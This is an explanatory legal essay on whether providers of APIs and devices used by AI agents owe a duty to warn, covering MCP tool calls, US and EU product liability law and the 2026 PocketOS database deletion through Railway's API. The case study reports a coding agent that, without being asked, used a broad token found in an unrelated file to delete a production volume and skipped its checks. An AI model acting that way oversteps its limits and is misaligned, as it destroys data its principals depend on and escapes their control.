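# The Duty to Warn for Providers of Tools That AI Agents Use

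## How an AI agent uses a tool, and what a failure-to-warn claim is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. These tools are software interfaces (APIs) and network-connected devices, such as a cloud company's interface for managing databases, an airline's booking system, or a pump with an internet address. A tool provider is the company that supplies the API or device, and it is often not the company that built the model or the agent.

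Product liability law has long required companies that make and sell dangerous goods to warn customers of hazards they would not recognise. Whether tool providers should have a similar duty towards agents is an open question. The duty would require them to state the limits of safe use and when an agent must stop. The question arose in practice in April 2026, when an agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS through an API of Railway, the company's hosting provider.

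The second example is a hypothetical laboratory hotplate that takes commands through a network API. It is safe at 300 °C for 30 minutes, but only while a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws off vapours) is running.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a single request from an agent that makes a tool do something. Agents can make these calls in several ways, including through ordinary web requests that the model writes itself. A common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its latest version dates from 28 July 2026. An MCP connection links an agent host to a server. The host is the application that runs the model, shows it the available tools and sends its calls. Hosts include Claude Code and Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). The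 server is a program that offers one or more tools. The tool provider often writes the server, but outsiders also write servers for other companies' APIs.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The hotplate's entry might read "heats the plate to a target temperature" and require one number in degrees Celsius. The entry can also include tool annotations, which are optional labels that can, for example, mark a tool as destructive.

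The host then merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry and gives the model access to it. The registry's text is the model's only source of information about the tools, apart from its training and any provider documentation it looks up.

Next, the model chooses a tool. When a chemist asks the agent to concentrate a solution, the model produces a structured request that names the heating tool and gives the value 280. The Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically, based on the context and the user's prompt. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that hosts ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, but a host can conform to the standard without following either recommendation.

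A credential authorises the call. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement for remote tools. The host attaches an access token to every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. Tokens carry scopes, such as permission to read files but not to write them. If the token lacks the scope a call needs, the server should refuse the call and name the required permission. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, adds that the server can also apply its own local policy. All of this is optional in MCP, however, and a tool running on the user's own machine uses whatever credentials it finds there. A valid token also establishes only that the caller may act, so a token that lets an agent heat the plate still works when the fume hood is off.

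Finally, the tool acts and replies. The server must validate the inputs, so it could reject a request for 900 °C. It can also reply that it needs more information from the user to complete the call. If the call fails because a value is out of range, the host should pass the error to the model so the model can correct the request and try again.

An agent usually needs more than one tool call to finish a task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a loop in which the agent breaks an instruction into subgoals, runs tools, evaluates the results and revises its plan. If a user tells such an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, it may search several airlines, enter the payment details and buy the ticket without further input, choosing every tool call itself.

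### What each party can see and control

The execution chain is the set of parties between an instruction and its effect: the model developer, the agent host, the deployer and the tool provider. One company may fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, develops the Claude models and makes Claude Code.

The model developer trains the model and can learn from testing where it tends to fail. The developer controls the model's general behaviour but has no particular knowledge of the chemist's bench or what is in the flask.

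The agent host has access to more of the exchange than any other party. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, which also controls connections, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. The host is therefore best placed to interrupt a tool call before it is sent.

The deployer is the person or business that puts the agent to work. The deployer sets the task, provides the credentials and knows the agent's surroundings, including whether the hood is on. It may never have read the tool's description, which the host shows to the model but not necessarily to anyone else.

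The tool provider understands the tool better than anyone and decides what the tool will do when a call arrives. Its view of the task is deliberately narrow. Under one of the Model Context Protocol's design principles, servers receive only the context they need and cannot read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The hotplate's server receives the number 280 but not the chemist's request, and it cannot detect whether the agent has used another tool to start the hood unless someone has connected the two.

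Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that knowledge is divided in the same way across AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the limitations. They conclude that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The tool provider is another party in that chain with only part of the relevant knowledge. Its position supports arguments on both sides. A company that cannot see the task can hardly warn about everything that might go wrong in it. But only the provider knows the safe temperature of the plate, and a warning is the ordinary way to pass on such a fact.

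### Three kinds of product defect

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, much of it made by judges. California's version is a convenient one to learn from, because its courts have spelled out the parts of a warning claim in some detail. (Whether an API counts as a product in the first place is a separate problem.)

The law recognises three kinds of defect, which the California Supreme Court set out in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016). A manufacturing defect is a flaw in production that makes the product differ from what the manufacturer intended. The standard example is the exploding Coca-Cola bottle in a 1944 case; another would be a hotplate that left the factory with a miswired thermostat. A design defect is present in every unit, because the product lacks a feature that safe use requires. To test for one, California courts ask whether the product performed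 as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A claimant might argue on either ground that the hotplate should have had an automatic cut-off.

A soundly designed and correctly built product can still have a warning defect, meaning that it is dangerous because it lacks adequate warnings or instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, uses the same three categories. Under its test, a product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

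That test is loose. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls it less clear than the rule for design defects, which requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The review supports a proposal by the law professors Henderson and Twerski to also require a "reasonable alternative warning". Someone suing the maker of the hotplate would then have to supply the wording of the missing warning. It would be useful to ask the same of anyone who thinks a tool provider should have said more.

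In Compliance Magazine, a trade publication, distinguishes warnings, which alert people to the existence and nature of a risk, from instructions, which explain how to use a product safely. For example, "Heated solvents give off harmful vapour" is a warning, and "Run only under a working fume hood" is an instruction. California courts consider whether proper use can avoid the danger. If it can, the manufacturer may have to give instructions. If the danger is unavoidable, as with a drug's side effects, the user needs a warning to decide whether to use the product at all. Most of what a provider could usefully tell an agent is instruction.

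Claims over missing instructions of this kind are old. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court described earlier claims against a wholesaler of dynamite fuse that failed to give the burning time and a manufacturer that failed to warn how, and how often, to adjust a vehicle's air brakes.

### The elements of the claim

Failure to warn is a claim that a product or its supplier is at fault because reasonable warnings or instructions were missing. Like other claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs, it is made up of duty, breach, causation and damage. California recognizes a strict-liability form and a negligence form, and a claimant may bring both. Judges read juries a standard instruction for each, published by the Judicial Council of California as *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) and *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025). Each instruction lists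 seven things the claimant must prove, which fit under the four headings as follows.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant made, distributed or sold the product. Its risks were known, or knowable from generally accepted science. They presented a substantial danger in intended or foreseeable use or misuse, and ordinary consumers would not have recognised them. | The defendant made, distributed or sold the product. It knew, or reasonably should have known, that the product was likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, and that users would not realise this. |
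| Breach | The defendant failed to warn or instruct adequately. | The defendant failed to warn or instruct adequately, and a reasonable company in its position would have done so. |
| Causation | The missing warning or instruction was a substantial factor in the harm. | The same. |
| Damage | The claimant suffered harm. | The same. |

The duty to warn covers dangers from foreseeable misuse, so a provider cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the agent should have behaved better. But a failure-to-warn claim fails if the harm would have happened even with a warning, so a provider is not liable for omitting a warning that no model would have read or that the agent would have overridden.

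### Why strict liability for warnings stays close to negligence

Under strict liability, a claimant normally doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer behaved unreasonably. For manufacturing and design defects, a court can assess the product without assessing the manufacturer's conduct. That separation is harder to make for warnings, and the California Supreme Court explained why in *Anderson*.

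Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, sued a group of asbestos manufacturers over his lung disease and went to trial on strict liability alone. The manufacturers wanted to show that the best science of the day could not have revealed the danger. Anderson replied that what they could have known was irrelevant if liability was strict. The California Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers on that point. The majority reasoned that to warn is to communicate something to someone, and asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" If the lack of a label were enough for liability, the majority said, every injury from an unlabelled product would lead to compensation and the manufacturer would become an insurer. The majority was also concerned that if any warning at all ended liability, companies could protect themselves with warnings so broad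 as to be useless.

Negligence and strict liability still differ when a company's own tests show no hazard but the scientific community already recognises one. A jury might find the company's silence reasonable and clear it of negligence, but it would still be strictly liable because the law holds it to the knowledge of an expert in the field. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought this was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since under either theory the claimant wins only if the defendant knew or should have known of the risk. For most practical purposes, Mosk seems right. The Restatement also treats the labels "negligence" and "strict liability" as not precisely relevant to warning claims.

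There is one older exception, from a 1976 case about a telescope. A California appeal court held that the duty does not depend on knowledge of the danger when the defect is in instructions essential to assembling and using the product. The Judicial Council of California still lists the decision among its authorities, although *Anderson* later stated the knowledge requirement in general terms.

A hotplate manufacturer can test its own plate, so the parties would seldom dispute its knowledge of the physical limit. They would argue about whether it could have known, when it sold the device, that an agent would run it unattended. Each published account of an agent misusing a tool makes that harder for the manufacturer to deny.

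### Usage limits and stop conditions

A usage limit is a bound on safe or permitted use, such as a rate, quantity, duration, scope or purpose. Many limits in API documentation, such as a billing quota of 10,000 calls a month, protect the provider. The Model Context Protocol's requirement that servers limit the rate of tool calls can also protect the provider, by preventing server overload. The hotplate's 300 °C maximum, by contrast, protects the people in the room and their property. A failure-to-warn claim requires a danger to someone, so failing to mention a billing quota does not give customers such a claim.

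An agent should also respond differently to the two kinds of limit. It should wait a minute and try again after a rate-limit error, but if a tool refuses a request because the temperature is too high, the agent should not look for another way to reach that temperature. Yet both can reach the model as a short error message with a number in it. Some limits also serve both purposes. A cap on the number of payments per hour, for example, protects both the bank's servers and the customer's account.

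A stop condition is a condition under which the agent must halt or hand the decision to a person. The agent can check a usage limit before it sends the call, since 280 is less than 300, and it can plan from the start to switch the plate off after half an hour. But the fume hood may fail in the twelfth minute, when the temperature and duration are both within bounds and no call is under way. An instruction to run the plate only under a working hood then helps only if something monitors the hood and can signal the agent or the plate when the hood stops working.

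## The deletion of PocketOS's database through Railway's API

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Railway hosted its database. An AI coding agent deleted that database while working on something else. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was the model developer, Cursor the agent host, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the tool provider.

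Most of the public record comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion. Railway published a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a few days later. Crane and Railway agree on the command that the agent sent, but differ on how much choice PocketOS had over the token and on what happened to the backups.

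### The task, the token and the call

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. According to Crane, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. That volume, a unit of storage that keeps its contents when an application restarts, held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using.

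The agent needed a credential to delete it, and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent sent Railway's API a web request containing the token, a single instruction, `volumeDelete`, and the volume's identifier. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

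The API did not require confirmation. In Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, a person has to confirm a deletion and then has 48 hours to reverse it. Abdelwahab says the API differs because its traditional users were deployment scripts and automated build systems, which rely on commands running as soon as the API authenticates them.

The agent wrote the web request itself instead of going through MCP, so it had none of the tool descriptions or annotations that an MCP server would have supplied. Railway had announced such a server for public testing a week earlier, in *Changelog #0286* (2026), and named Cursor among the products that could connect to it. Users of the server choose which workspaces and projects an agent may reach. Railway had marked one of the server's seven tools, which commits pending changes, as destructive so that the host would prompt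 the user first. Crane objects that Railway was promoting this server to users of coding agents while the company's API lacked basic protections. Abdelwahab answers that the server issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. This could not protect PocketOS, because its agent had found an older token and called the API directly.

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also cited a standing rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the call, because a model asked to explain itself generates new text rather than retrieving a record of its earlier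 reasoning. Readers could check a session log to see whether the agent had opened the documentation, but Crane's post does not include one. The rule as quoted is also narrower than Crane's account suggests, because it covers commands for git, a version-control program, not requests to delete cloud storage.

Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop tool calls from destroying production environments, but these guardrails did not stop the call that deleted PocketOS's database.

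### Three days without the data

Within ten minutes, Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect vehicles, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from calendar entries, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe (a payment processor). Rental companies that had signed up within the past three months were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe was still billing them. By the time Crane posted about the deletion, PocketOS had its customers working again from the old backup, though with large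 gaps in their data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, which seems to oversimplify what happened, since the 30 hours in Crane's post are the time Crane had waited for an answer from Railway.

On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Cooper had reported a successful recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had all of it back. PocketOS and its customers had still gone about three days without the records and done a lot of emergency work by hand.

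The recovery contradicted Crane's first report, which said the backups were deleted with the volume because Railway stored them inside it. According to Abdelwahab, the API call also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway separately keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used for the restoration. Crane's mistake was understandable, given what the dashboard showed and what Railway's documentation said about backups.

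### The dispute over the token

Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it gave unrestricted control. Crane adds that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

Abdelwahab disputes the first claim. Railway offered four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one group of projects, and a project token to one project or just one of its environments. The fourth level, OAuth, lets a user grant particular permissions to an outside application. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest of the four. Abdelwahab mostly concedes the second claim, acknowledging that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route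 produced a token with more access than the work required.

Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but Crane is also right that an ordinary token could not be limited to domain changes. The first three levels limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what it can do there. A project token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane wanted a token for managing web domains, and a company's public domains usually point to its production system. Railway's description mentions nothing that would prevent a production token made for that purpose from deleting a production volume.

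It is harder to establish what wording Crane saw when creating the token, in April or earlier. By December 2026, Railway described the account token on its *Public API* page as having the broadest scope and told customers not to share it with anyone, but the token-creation screen may have displayed different wording.

### What Railway had disclosed, and where

Railway had published the main facts about deletion before the incident, but on separate pages. The plainest statement was in its developer guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*. In a copy from 14 April, the entry on deleting a volume reads: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The entry does not mention backups or that the dashboard handles deletions differently. Abdelwahab later said the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", but the guide listed deletion alongside the API's other ordinary functions.

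Railway documented the effect on backups on another page, *Backups*, which opens by describing a feature that enables recovery of everything stored in volumes. A list of caveats near the end includes the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." That sentence was there by February 2026, though it refers to wiping a volume, not deleting one. At least one customer had noticed the problem months before the incident. In the support thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny said they often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too. Another customer replied that there seemed to be no way to protect them.

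The third disclosure concerned the undo window, the period in which a customer can reverse a destructive command. Railway had announced a way to recover deleted volumes in August 2025 (Railway, 2025), and its documentation on volumes described a 48-hour recovery window. The window did not cover deletions made through the API.

A different customer discovered this on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them and mistakenly chose the one that held production data. Nothing in the post suggests that an AI agent was involved.

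A Railway employee replied that the API call deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and quoted the sentence from the developer guide. The employee said the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, where Railway queues the deletion and emails the customer a restoration link. They wrote that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The thread later closed automatically for inactivity, with no mention of recovery.

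The forum does not show the exact date of that reply, but a copy saved on 31 May labels it two months old. With the usual rounding of such labels, that puts it at around 16 April or earlier. Railway's support staff therefore almost certainly knew before the PocketOS incident that a customer had lost production data through this call, and why the recovery window had not helped. Their explanation was clearer than anything in the developer guide, but they gave it in a reply to one customer. The reply does not show whether the volumes documentation said that the window was limited to the dashboard.

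An agent could have found at least some of this material. In the same update that announced the MCP server, Railway said it had published its full documentation in a format that coding agents could index more easily. But the agent had to look for it, and the API did not return the warning and wait for an answer before deleting the volume.

### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to volumes deleted through the API. It announced the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* and gave the deletion of a production database by an AI agent as the reason. Abdelwahab reported that Railway had also begun to delay the deletion of backups and would re-examine how customers choose a token's level of access. A reply on Railway's support forum, in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed that the API call now had the same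 grace period as the dashboard. Another, in document8n's thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, said that Railway was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could not remove both, but still advised customers to keep a copy elsewhere.

It is less clear which deletions the undo window covers. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" through the API were now reversible for 48 hours. On 18 June a customer clearing out empty duplicates accidentally deleted a live project through Railway's command-line tool (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). Railway replied that deletions through the command line or the API take effect "immediately and permanently" and that the window covered only the dashboard. Two months later Railway's support bot gave a different answer. In the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026),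 it told a customer who wanted to delete a volume that volumes holding data stay for 48 hours and that nobody could shorten the wait.

The new window may protect a volume deleted on its own but not one deleted along with its project. Or the June reply may have repeated the old rule. Either way, customers were still getting conflicting information about when a deletion becomes final well after Railway announced that it had solved the problem.

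### Crane's five demands

Crane's post ends with five requirements that any company should meet before it markets agent access to an API that can destroy data. Railway has only partly met them.

1. Destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by email or text message. Railway's announcements describe an undo window but no such confirmation for API calls.
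2. Customers should be able to limit tokens by operation, environment and resource. In August 2026 a customer asked on the support forum for a read-only token to give to an agent. The accepted answer in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, from another user, was that Railway had none.
3. Backups should not be in the same volume as the data they protect. Railway said it was working on this, but in December 2026 its *Backups* page still carried the caveat about wiping a volume.
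4. Providers should publish commitments on recovery after data loss. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor the May changelog offers one.
5. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives to a model, should not be the only safety layer. Crane wants enforcement in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive commands. The undo window is a control of this kind, since it works even if the agent ignores every instruction.

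Crane complains about missing warnings, especially the lack of one when Railway issued the token, but none of the five demands is for a better warning. Four are for changes to how the systems work, and the other is for a published commitment on recovery.

Before Railway recovered the data, Crane also wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. No lawsuit or settlement had become public by early December 2026. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in April, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

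## Whether an API or device is a product, and which losses the law covers

If PocketOS had brought a product liability claim against Railway over a missing warning, it would first have had to show that Railway sold it a product and that the law covered its losses. Railway could have replied that it sells a service. Product liability also compensates only certain losses, chiefly injury to people and damage to their property, whereas PocketOS lost business records and several days of work.

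### Software as a product in American law

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Services do not qualify, even commercial ones.

The hotplate is a product. An API is harder to classify, because the customer sends requests to a program on the provider's computers and never takes delivery of it. The Restatement's commentary suggests an analogy with commercial law, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. An API that anyone can sign up for is mass-marketed, but its provider also runs it day to day, as a service company would.

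For decades American courts treated software as a service. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts generally decided disputes over programs under contract law, using the agreements that users must accept. As late as March 2023, in *Jacobs v. Meta*, a California court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", though it did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, in litigation over young people's use of social media, a federal judge in California looked at the platforms' functions separately and found that some were more like tangible property than like ideas or expression.

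A federal judge in Florida applied similar reasoning to an AI system in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character A.I., a chatbot app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence and let most of the case proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product because the alleged defect lay in its design.

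The *Garcia* ruling allowed a failure-to-warn claim to go ahead, as well as a claim against Google as a component maker. The claim against Google was based on allegations that it had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and the computing infrastructure behind it.

The ruling is a weak precedent, however. The judge was deciding whether the complaint stated a valid claim and had to assume that its allegations were true. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal on the question, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the decision. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give claimants "false hope".

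Lawyers often cite the 2026 jury verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* as the next step. A 20-year-old woman blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendation systems for her addiction and depression, and on 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube liable. The law firm Epstein Becker Green said the jury applied product liability logic to algorithmic design.

That description is misleading about what counts as a product. In October 2023, the court handling California's coordinated social media cases ruled that the platforms were not products under product liability law, but let negligence claims continue. The jury then found, as McWaters and Stubblefield report, that the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms. The verdict is evidence that a company can lose a case over the design of its software without a court classifying that software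 as a product. As a trial verdict, it binds no other court, and any appeal was still undecided when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it in April.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago on 4 March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life treats an AI system as a service. A woman who had settled a disability claim allegedly used ChatGPT to try to reopen it and to write court filings. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the court process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law without a license*.

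OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the suit. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), it argued that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT. A tool provider could make much the same argument about an agent and its deployer. The case was still pending in October, when Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, pointed out a weakness in the insurer's case: it relied on an older Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals instead of the one that bars corporations from providing legal services.

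None of these cases concerns an API that businesses use to run their own systems. A court following *Garcia* would probably ask which part of the tool caused the harm. A complaint that Railway's `volumeDelete` command destroys data immediately, without confirmation, is about the design of a function. A complaint that a page in Railway's developer guide was badly written seems to be more about expression. A failure-to-warn claim involves both, since it concerns words that should have accompanied a function. *Garcia* suggests that such a claim can survive if the plaintiff identifies a dangerous function and not merely an unhelpful page.

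### Negligence without a product

Someone harmed by a tool that is not a product can still sue for ordinary negligence, which applies to services as well as goods. The court asks whether the company owed the claimant a duty of care and met the standard of a reasonable business. For doctors and lawyers, much of that standard comes from their profession. API companies have no such profession, so a court would have to consider industry practice and what the company did elsewhere. For example, PocketOS could have pointed to the safeguards in Railway's own dashboard.

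Losing strict liability hurts a plaintiff less in a warning case than in a design case, because after *Anderson* strict liability for warnings differs little from negligence. The bigger problem is establishing a duty to people outside the contract. A manufacturer generally owes a duty to anyone its product might foreseeably injure, but a service company can more easily argue that it owed no duty to strangers, such as the car rental companies that dealt with PocketOS and never with Railway.

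Negligence also does not remove the limits on which losses a claimant can recover.

### The economic loss rule

When a machine breaks down without injuring anyone or damaging other property, its buyer has lost only money. American courts generally leave that loss to contract law. Under the economic loss rule, the buyer cannot recover it in tort, whether for strict liability or negligence.

The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the turbine manufacturer after defective parts damaged the turbines and put the ships out of service. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to stop a product from damaging itself. It reasoned that businesses can negotiate over quality and price, buy insurance and demand warranties, and that tort liability for every lost profit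 could have no practical limit. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states apply a similar rule.

The rule does not apply to personal injury or to damage to "other property", meaning property other than the defective product. In *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed homeowners to sue the manufacturers of defective windows because the windows had damaged the walls and floors around them. Once a product has damaged other property, the owner can usually also recover the financial losses that follow from that damage.

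For a deleted database, the issue is therefore whether the records count as other property. Arguably they do, because PocketOS and its customers created them and Railway only stored them. Deleting them would then be like burning down a warehouse with the customer's goods inside. But tort law developed its idea of property damage around physical things, and American courts have not settled how to treat data. Some courts also ask whether the contract was meant to deal with the kind of loss that occurred. Customers pay a database host mainly to keep their data intact, so the loss looks like a failure to deliver what they paid for. In Railway's case, this argument seems stronger than the warehouse comparison. It would be weaker for the provider of a calendar tool that erased a customer's unrelated files.

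If the data is not other property, PocketOS can claim only under its contract with Railway, and contracts for such services often cap what the customer can recover.

The rental companies would be in a worse position, since they had no contract with Railway. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers when a gas leak forced thousands of residents to leave the area. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, and the California Supreme Court refused to let them recover their lost income in negligence. California makes an exception where the defendant and claimant have a "special relationship", for instance because the defendant's contract was meant to benefit the claimant. A contract to host PocketOS's software would probably not create one merely because PocketOS had customers.

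The same rule would defeat many other claims over agents' mistakes, even if the tool's warnings were poor. An agent that books the wrong flight or pays an invoice twice causes only financial loss.

### What counts as a product under the European directive

The European Union has largely settled the product question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces rules from 1985. It imposes liability without fault, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

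Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. The directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting the articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. An API that executes commands is therefore very likely to involve a product. Hosting is less clear, because the directive does not apply to services as such. Railway's deletion program is software, but the storage space it rents out may be only a service.

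Information is not a product either, and the recitals give e-books and mere source code as examples. Railway's developer guide would therefore not be a product by itself, but it could still count as part of a product's instructions.

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who wrote an MCP server and published the code for free would not be liable. But a company that built the volunteer's server into a commercial product could be liable for defects in the server.

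The directive also treats a "related service" as a component of a product. This is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a service that monitors and regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. A cloud service that passes an agent's commands to the hotplate would be similar, if the manufacturer supplied it or consented to another company supplying it. Merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. Publishing an API would therefore not make the hotplate's manufacturer responsible for every agent that used it, but presenting a particular company's agent as part of the product could.

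### How a court would judge a defect

The directive has no separate category of warning defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's labelling, design and technical features, and the instructions for using it
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through a network connection
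- the needs of the people it is meant for
- mandatory safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity

A missing stop condition in the hotplate's instructions would be one factor among several. A clear warning would not necessarily protect the manufacturer, because under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

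Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals mention a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Elsewhere they describe foreseeable use as "readily predictable human behaviour", which does not obviously include a mistake by an AI agent. The agent's mistake fits better under the factor for connected products. A manufacturer that offers a network API in 2026 can expect customers to connect agents to it.

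Article 7 also provides that a later update does not, on its own, prove that the earlier version was defective. Railway's decision to extend its undo window in May would therefore not have proved that the API was defective in April.

If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, Article 9 allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut this presumption. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to benefit from it.

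A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is similar to the position in *Anderson*, except that the company has the burden of proof. Member states may remove the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company can normally also escape liability if the defect arose after the product went on the market, but not if it came from software or a related service that remained under the manufacturer's control, as an API usually does.

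### Which losses Europeans can recover, and from whom

Only human beings can claim under the directive, not companies, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may take over the claim. Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

1. death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
2. damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
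3. destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes"

The second and third categories treat mixed work and private use differently. Physical damage to a laptop used for both is covered, but the recitals exclude the loss of files used for both, to avoid an excessive number of claims.

Compensation for private data includes the cost of recovering it. If the owner can restore the data from a backup at no cost, there may be no material loss to compensate. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), written for German consumers, lists this new right to compensation as one of the law's main changes.

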